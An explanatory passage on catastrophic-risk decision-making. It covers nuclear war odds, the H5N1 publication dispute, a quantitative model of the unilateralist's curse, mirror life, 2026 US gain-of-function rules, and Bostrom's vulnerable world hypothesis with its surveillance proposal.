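The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. Two or more states have had the bomb for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war between them had been 1% a year throughout, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one. The record would be really surprising, with a chance of less than one in twenty, only if the yearly risk had been about 4% or more. A yearly risk of one in a thousand also fits the record, and Bunn warns that even that adds up over the long term (to nearly 10% in a century).

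The risk has also varied from year to year. Bunn cites Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was one in three, and a 2022 estimate by US agencies of a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. If such guesses are even roughly right, most of the danger comes from a few weeks of crisis, and how well a small number of leaders behave in those weeks matters most.

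Keeping N at nine instead of Kennedy's 25 should have cut the risk by nearly two thirds if the extra states had been as dangerous as the existing ones, but they might have been less dangerous. Sweden and Switzerland both considered building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, and it's hard to see either starting a nuclear war. The treaty was best at keeping out states that could do without a bomb. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are involved in some of the world's most dangerous conflicts, got one anyway. But American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, where a bomb would have been much more worrying than in Sweden or Switzerland.

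At least one comparison within a single state supports the strategy of better holders. The Defense Department's official list records 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, 31 of them by the end of 1968 and only one in the following twelve years. The United States was one holder throughout, so the number of nuclear states cannot explain the drop. The most likely cause is a change of practice in 1968, when the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock after one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. The list is incomplete, and an accident with a bomb is not a nuclear war, but the drop is still the clearest evidence in this case that anyone lowered p.

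Most of the remaining effects are impossible to separate. The locks, the screening, the hotline and the negotiations that led to the treaty all came within a few years of the Cuban missile crisis, so any of them could have made the world safer after that decade, as could the fear the crisis caused among leaders.

The two strategies can also conflict. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the attacks of 11 September 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. Officials also debated whether to share the technology of permissive action links, but decided that they legally could not, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping other states with nuclear weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

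## Bird flu research and the decisions of well-meaning scientists

Governments with nuclear weapons deliberately threaten each other, but almost everyone in the dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 wanted to prevent a pandemic. They disagreed about whether publishing two papers would reduce or increase the risk, and several of them could have acted on their own view without anyone else's consent.

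### Who could publish

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily between people, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for experiments to find out whether it could. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Fouchier sent his results to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

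It was unclear who should decide what happened next. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and either journal could have printed its paper. The US government had no procedure for withholding such results. It turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts whose advice neither the authors nor the journals had to follow.

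The board's 22 voting members and their advisers argued for more than five weeks, in hundreds of e-mails and over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November 2011 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never asked for such a restriction before. Its members feared that N would grow in two ways. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they said that they were unanimous and that the details could help someone build a similar virus to do harm. They also feared that publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely, as Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends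 Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would suspend this kind of work for 60 days. They acted partly out of public spirit, but Fouchier acknowledged that they were also worried the government might step in and stop the work, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details with only the right people, and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts anyway. They preferred full publication after the authorities had reviewed the safety questions and explained the research to the public.

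The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, that they could improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, while the benefits would come slowly because existing monitoring systems were not equipped to use the information.

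Both the evidence and the options had changed between the two votes. In November the members could choose a middle course. By March the director of the NIH had told them that export controls and freedom-of-information laws ruled out restricted sharing any time soon, so they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the presentations had favoured publication. Another, Michael Imperiale, admitted he had considered that the NIH funded both the flu studies and many of the board's members, but said he had voted for publication according to his conscience.

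The US government accepted the new advice in April, as Medical Xpress' *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reports, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The research pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. Forty of the scientists ended it in January 2013 with a letter that supported resuming work in countries that had dealt with the safety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Kawaoka told reporters that "the greater risk is not doing research", as quoted in Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused either paper since, but one good outcome is little evidence of whether the gamble was wise.

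### The most optimistic person decides

In the end nobody published against the board's advice, but if anyone with the details had wanted to, the others could not have stopped them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful action too often when any member can take it alone, even if every member cares only about the common good.

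One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought in wild rabbits, but almost none did. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two shipped from England, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The model has N agents, any of whom can take the action. The action's true value to the world is V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. No agent knows V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another, and they average zero, so no agent is biased.

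Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, an agent wrongly acts only if the error is larger than −V, which has probability 1 − F(−V). Putting this in place of p in the risk formula for independent holders gives

chance that someone acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Here p comes from honest misjudgement. It measures neither malice nor clumsiness, and screening people for good character would not lower it.

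Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One agent acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. The average estimate is still about −1, which is correct, but the decision depends on the highest estimate, which in a group of ten is usually much too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

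### Fewer agents or better information?

In this example, halving the number of agents from ten to five lowers the chance of a mistake from 82% to 58%. Keeping all ten agents but giving them better information, so that the standard deviation of their errors is halved, lowers it much further, to 21%. The next table repeats the comparison for other values of V.

| True value | Ten agents | Five agents | Ten agents, half the error |
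|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 99.4% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| −0.5 | 97.5% | 84.2% | 82.2% |
| −1 | 82.2% | 57.8% | 20.6% |
| −2 | 20.6% | 10.9% | 0.03% |

Better information is much more effective than fewer agents when the action is clearly harmful, and less effective when the harm is small compared with the errors. The point where the two strategies are equally effective does not depend on the number of agents. If x is the harm divided by the standard deviation of the errors, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors measured in standard deviations, the chance that all N agents hold back is F(x)^N. Halving the number of agents changes this to F(x)^(N/2), and halving the standard deviation changes it to F(2x)^N. Halving the standard deviation is therefore better whenever F(2x)^2 is larger than F(x), which for normal errors means an x above about 0.47.

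The vote on Fouchier's paper gives a rough idea of how large the true value might be, relative to people's errors, in a real dispute. If a group's errors are normal and unbiased, a two-to-one split suggests a true value about 0.43 standard deviations from zero. If the vote had gone 12 to 6 against publication, the case would have been just inside the range where having fewer people able to publish does more good than halving everyone's error. Even when the true value is small compared with the errors, the harm can be large. If experts' estimates differ by millions of deaths, an action that looks like a close call could kill a great many people.

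The result also depends on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which means they are almost never very large. Real judgement probably produces more large errors. An extreme alternative is the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar hump but much fatter tails. With V at −1 and a spread of 1, ten agents with Cauchy errors go ahead 94% of the time. Halving the spread lowers that to 80%, and halving the number of agents lowers it to 76%, so better information no longer has the advantage. Making ordinary estimates more accurate does little good if the danger comes from the occasional person who is wildly wrong.

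All of this assumes agents with a common goal, since among rivals in a race better information can even raise the risk.

### Lifting the curse

As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good, or block an action alone, should become less willing to do so, until the group is no longer expected to act (or refrain) too often.

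The most obvious approach is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the other agents are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous action. People can also disagree even when they have the same facts, as the board's members did in March 2012.

Agents who cannot talk to each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by supposing that their own decision determines the outcome. A decision to go ahead does so only if everyone else has decided against it, and their restraint is evidence that the optimist is wrong. So an agent should act only when its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. Under one set of assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With four agents and a true value of −1, that threshold cuts the chance that someone goes ahead from 50% to 9%. It rarely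 blocks an action worth +1, which still goes ahead 94% of the time.

Most people can't do that calculation in their heads, so under the third approach they keep their own beliefs and defer only in how they act. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine its result. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though nobody is likely to adopt that rule. The table compares some of these rules for five agents with a standard deviation of 1, using figures calculated from the model.

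| Rule | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One person decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| All five pool their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A central decision-maker is much safer than five people acting independently but clearly less safe than five people voting, because individual errors can cancel out in a vote. This is some evidence against simply reducing the number of agents to one.

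The last row shows the reverse of the curse. If any one of the five can block an action, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and a good action is blocked more often than not. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have this power, although many of their vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

Scientists have sometimes deferred to a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. They kept to the pause until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California drew up guidelines. The bird flu researchers had this precedent in mind in 2012.

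Deferring to a vote leaves open who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among everyone able to take an action may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability to take it. Most of those at the Geneva meeting, for example, had made careers in flu research, so it isn't surprising that they valued it more highly than did a board that also included experts in security and law. A wider vote would correct this, but it would include people who cannot judge the research without seeing the disputed details.

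National laws have a similar limit. They can settle a disagreement within a country, but the country with the most favorable view of the research will still allow it. During the pause, Dutch advisers judged the existing safety conditions at Fouchier's laboratory still adequate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest level of containment for such viruses, according to *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012).

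### Objections to the model and to conformity

The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for nuclear weapons, because scientists read the same journals and attend the same briefings, and so tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each agent's error comes from something they all share, the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead drops from 82% to 54%. If they share the whole error, ten agents behave like one and the chance is 16%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken voting as a remedy, because a vote among people who all make the same mistake goes wrong 16% of the time, however many of them vote. The board moved from a unanimous vote for restriction to a two-thirds majority for publication in four months. New evidence and the loss of the middle option explain some of that shift, but people with independent opinions don't usually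 change their minds together.

Conformity can also block good actions, and history has many examples. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that conformity could help already powerful groups, such as mafia bosses, hold together. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, emphasizes the paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support it.

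Their answer is partly that people remember the lone rebels who turned out to be right. They also suggest that past scholars were far too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them towards a better balance. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) suggests that people's instinct to go along with a group may still offset the curse. If so, telling them to conform more would make things worse. The instinct could well have this effect in office meetings, but that is harder to believe of scientists, who win prizes for being first.

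The historical record is also a poor guide to the most serious risks. It includes only unilateral acts that humanity survived, because nobody would be left to record one that ended civilization, however likely such acts had been. The case for conformity is strongest where an action could do irreversible harm on that scale, and much weaker where people can notice and undo a mistake.

Another LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse affects agents who take their own estimates at face value and isn't a general flaw of collective action. It says people who allow for their own fallibility can avoid most of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational agents, so the disagreement is about how people behave.

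There seems to be no direct laboratory test of the unilateralist's curse, and the closest evidence comes from auctions. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked business students to bid for jars of coins and other small items, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The bidders did not correct for the fact that winning meant they had probably guessed too high. A scientist deciding whether to release something dangerous might be more careful than students bidding for themselves in a classroom, but the result suggests that people do not make this correction unprompted.

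### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 researchers tried to settle a question of this kind before anyone could act on it, warning in *Science* against creating "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally limit bacteria might be unable to infect it. The researchers could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, according to the abstract quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024).

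Some scientists had already begun work towards mirror-image organisms. Several of the scientists who issued the warning had seen making them as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They proposed that nobody should pursue that goal without compelling evidence that it is safe. They would still allow work on individual mirror-image molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

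The danger remains uncertain because no mirror organism exists. British government science advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The 2024 warning estimated that the ability to build a mirror organism was at least a decade away, but the October 2026 *Straits Times* article says advances in AI and synthetic biology are bringing it closer.

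According to Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*, scientists so far know of no group trying to create mirror life, and John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed that creating it was a very bad idea. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued a warning about mirror life, and in July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to ensure that nobody anywhere creates it. Specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the risks. Proposals now include global rules and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

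Scientists probably found it easier to agree about mirror life than about bird flu, for two reasons. They raised the issue years before anyone had a result to publish, so nobody had to give up finished work. The benefits of a whole mirror organism, as opposed to mirror molecules, are also small compared with the possible harm, so informed people mostly reach the same conclusion.

In the model this corresponds to a very negative V. If the harm is three times the standard deviation, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 1.3% with ten agents, 13% with a hundred and 74% with a thousand. A consensus among the few people who could attempt something today may therefore not be enough once many more can, and the warning does not deter someone who wants the harm. Such people could also learn from the warning what to aim for, so publishing it was a decision of the kind the model describes.

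### The rules in 2026

The bird flu dispute led the US government to write rules for making decisions about risky research earlier. On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government released a policy requiring federal agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they funded. It revised its rules several times and replaced them in July 2026 with a much stricter policy.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, and that could have serious consequences for society. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*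 that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Research that might fall under the ban has to go through several reviews. The scientist and an institutional committee assess the risks and benefits, a single national review body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Unlike in 2011, most of the review happens before the experiment, when the work is easy to stop and there is nothing yet to leak.

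The drawback, as in the last row of the table of rules, is that good projects can be rejected. If the institution, the national body and the agency can each in effect stop a project, and each independently rejects a good one 16% of the time, about 40% of good projects would be rejected. Reviewers who see each other's reasoning should do better than that, but the worry is real. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

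The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, though institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review system is running. The NIH has also drafted a policy covering all biohazards to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from the years after Asilomar. Public comments on the draft closed in October, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

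The policy's main gap is privately funded research, because it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks. A November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, also remains legal and mostly eligible for federal funds. Other countries set their own rules, so scientists who disagree with the American ban can still do the work in a country that allows it.

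## A weapon that almost anyone could make: Bostrom's vulnerable world

The bird flu viruses came from two laboratories, so a committee could at least talk to everyone who had made them. That would be impossible if ordinary people could cause a catastrophe with household materials. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody discovered a weapon that easy to make, and what a civilization could do about it.

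### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs based on it need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

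In that history Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The universities close their physics departments, the dismissed physicists wonder what the secret is, and some of them work it out. Then one of them publishes it, perhaps from a sincere belief that the ban is wrong, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Even if nobody published it, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

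The government could instead restrict the materials by banning glass and seizing batteries, but it would probably have enough support to do so only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon many cities, live without glass or electricity, and face police raids, paid informers and execution on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

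Such a simple recipe could go unsuspected until people understood enough to use it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a hypothetical example based on known chemistry. On a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide, nobody would ever have seen a fire. But a chemist who made a little oxygen and a hot enough spark could set the sand alight, and the fire would sustain itself by breaking down the carbon dioxide. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry.

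### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put it back. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

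- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have as wide a range of motives as they do today. Many want money, power or comfort, and the few in the apocalyptic residual would destroy civilization.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. A world could therefore be vulnerable without facing extinction.

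Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Nielsen doubts that anyone could test it in the usual way, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. They can point out that no invention has destroyed civilization yet, but this record includes only what humanity survived, as does the record of unilateral acts.

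Easy nukes are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. How easy it has to be depends on how much harm each attempt does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

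In a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the devastation, but they have a strong motive to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so the side that strikes first survives almost unharmed. Ordinary fear of the other side is enough to start a war, even if neither government is unusually wicked. In the risk formula, N is tiny and p is large, the reverse of a Type-1 world.

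In a Type-2b vulnerability, many small harms add up to devastation, so no one holds the means to cause it alone. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, everyday transport, industry and farming might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees, even though no one person's emissions would have made a noticeable difference.

Bostrom also describes a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology has a hidden flaw that ruins everyone by bad luck. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected six, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. A similar mistake in a more dangerous experiment could devastate the world even if there were no apocalyptic residual.

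### How many people would do it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. With a world population of 8.3 billion, that would be over 8,300 people. He bases this on an argument rather than a count. Human characters and circumstances vary so much, he argues, that some fraction of people will take almost any action, however self-defeating. Those who set off easy nukes would also include extortionists, people out for revenge, people with delusions, and people who just wanted to see what would happen. Most of them would not want humanity to end, so the residual is larger than the group of people who do.

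The narrower group may be very small. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) also reason from the diversity of human beliefs, but conclude only that at least a handful of people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. The figure of 8,300 is about a thousand times larger than a handful, and nobody has data that would narrow the gap much.

Groups with this aim have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, such groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their capabilities, and terrorists are extremely unlikely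 to cause existential harm in the near or medium term.

They argue partly that destroying humanity would currently take several people, and that in most cases all of them would have to want it. Few ideologies can persuade a whole group to want that. They name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, the most extreme forms of environmentalism, and strong negative utilitarianism. Most violent extremists have more limited aims. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* gives the example of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 but wanted his own group to survive and prevail. The need for accomplices has probably been one of the best protections against the residual, and a Type-1 technology would remove it.

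Some recent attackers seem closer to the residual. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, describes online subcultures in which people embrace violence to affirm that existence is futile and cruel. Its examples include the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Lawfare notes that many such attackers, like many school shooters, are suicidal, so the threat of punishment would do little to stop them. But a person who wants to kill strangers and then die does not necessarily want to kill everyone, and it is hard to tell how many of these attackers would have used a more destructive weapon.

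Most people want humanity to continue. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) found, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society. But a sample of that size can't measure the residual. Even if the researchers had asked all 2,147 whether they would end humanity, and all had honestly said no, the share of people who would could still be as high as one in 700.

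### Four ways out

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world, and three of them fit one or the other of Turchin's two strategies. Changing people's preferences produces better agents. Preventive policing reduces the number of effective agents among individuals, because people who want to cause a catastrophe no longer can. Global governance does the same among states.

Restricting technological development fits neither strategy because it changes the tools, not the agents, although it does stop new holders of dangerous tools from appearing. Bostrom thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate forever. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, scientists could work on detecting disease outbreaks instead of finding cheaper ways to enrich uranium. A good enough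 defence can end a vulnerability, but it usually has to be in place almost everywhere before the first attack, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Why halving the residual achieves so little

Bostrom expects changing people's preferences to help little in a Type-1 world. If one person can devastate civilization, a residual of 4,000 people is as dangerous as one of 8,000. Even if devastating civilization takes an attack in each of several hundred cities, 4,000 people may be more than enough. He estimates that halving the residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%.

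To see where this comes from, let M be the number of willing people who have access to the weapon, and let K be the number needed to devastate civilization. Disaster happens if M is at least as large as K. Nobody knows K before the weapon exists. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let them kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. K is then about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on up the scale. If it can lie anywhere within D orders of magnitude, starting from one, then

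risk = log10(M) / D

as long as M is no larger than the largest possible K. Halving M subtracts log10(2), or 0.30, from the top of the fraction. The risk therefore falls by 0.30 / D, which is 10 percentage points if K could lie anywhere within three orders of magnitude and 6 points if it could lie within five. Starting from near-certain disaster, that matches Bostrom's estimate.

The next table works this out for four orders of magnitude, so that the number of attackers needed is somewhere between one and 10,000.

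| Willing people with access (M) | Risk of devastation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |

To halve the risk, people would have to make the group a hundred times smaller. Bostrom's other numbers can make the outlook worse. If each attacker could kill a million people, about 1,200 attackers could kill 15% of humanity, and halving a residual group of 8,300 would still leave more than enough to do so.

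The argument depends on M being large. Suppose that only 50 people have access, that one person in a thousand is willing, and that one attacker is enough. The chance that at least one of the 50 is willing is 4.9%, and halving the share of willing people lowers it to 2.5%. So when willing people with access are rare enough that there may be none, improving motives lowers the risk almost in proportion to the drop in the share of willing people.

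Bostrom's calculation also covers only whether the disaster happens, not when. Halving the number of willing people could still delay it, as in Sotos's model. Delay is valuable if a defence is being developed, and Bostrom argues that even a month could matter.

### Does the same objection apply to access?

M is the number of people with access multiplied by the share of them who are willing. Halving either one halves M and lowers the risk by the same few points, so the two strategies are equally effective here, as they were in the simple formula.

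Restricting access has the advantage that people know how to cut it by far more than half. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody else needs to own a machine that makes it. If a weapon could be made only in specialized laboratories with a total staff of 8,300, the number of people with access would be a million times smaller than the world's population. If one person in a million were willing to use the weapon, the chance that any of the staff was willing would be less than 1%. No known method makes murderous wishes a million times rarer.

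But cutting access works only for weapons that need something scarce. In the easy nukes scenario, the ingredients are already in every home, so it is as hopeless as cutting the residual. A rule that halves the number of people with access also may not halve M, because harmless people will obey it while the few who want to do harm look for a way around it.

### Where better motives do help

Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives in Type-2a cases, because only a few actors have to change. A technology that rewarded whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He admits this would be difficult, but thinks it would be easier than persuading nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He doesn't say how anyone would do it, and rivals could not easily copy Finland and Sweden, which were one kingdom until 1809.

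Improving people's motives helps less in Type-2b cases. Suppose that some action saves each person a certain share of their annual income, and that civilization collapses if half of humanity does it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% could be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% rather than 1% to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving was between 1% and 2%. A tax that cancelled the saving would work without changing anyone's motives, if enough states agreed to impose it.

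He also sees a use for screening laboratory staff. When a dangerous technology is new, people without expert training and special equipment may not be able to use it for several years. Careful hiring during those years could keep it away from destructive people while others prepare a more lasting defence. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess whether staff with access are suitable, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom points out that someone who fails such a check can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks mainly protect microbe samples, although information is increasingly what matters.

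Bostrom discusses screening under preference modification, but it doesn't change anyone's preferences. It reduces the number of holders by removing people with dangerous motives, so it combines the two strategies. It works only if the screeners can recognize a dangerous person. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist who worked on anthrax at an army biodefence laboratory.

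Bostrom notes that making many people slightly more benevolent could also help indirectly, because society might become cooperative enough to build stronger institutions. Otherwise he expects little from this approach, unless someone finds a way to re-engineer human nature worldwide, for example by biological means.

### Watching everyone

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing as the ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. People would keep their wishes and their knowledge, but they would no longer be holders, because someone would stop them before they finished.

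To show what this might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could use such a system.

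Bostrom calculates that if the cost of continuous surveillance fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For today's population, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the surveillance might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The $140 is an illustrative threshold, not an estimate of what a real system would cost.

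The system would have to be extremely reliable. If there are 8,300 people in the residual and one is enough for disaster, stopping 99.9% of them still leaves eight. It would also have to avoid accusing innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that ratio requires a test that wrongly flags at most one innocent person in 10,000, and about 830,000 innocent people would still go to prison. A milder version would require only people on a list of serious suspects to wear the tags.

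Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason in favour of such powers, that its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and that he has not weighed it against the reasons against them. But he warns against waiting for proof. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could turn it into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could therefore build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, though that would also help any later government that wanted to become a tyranny.

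### Governing every state

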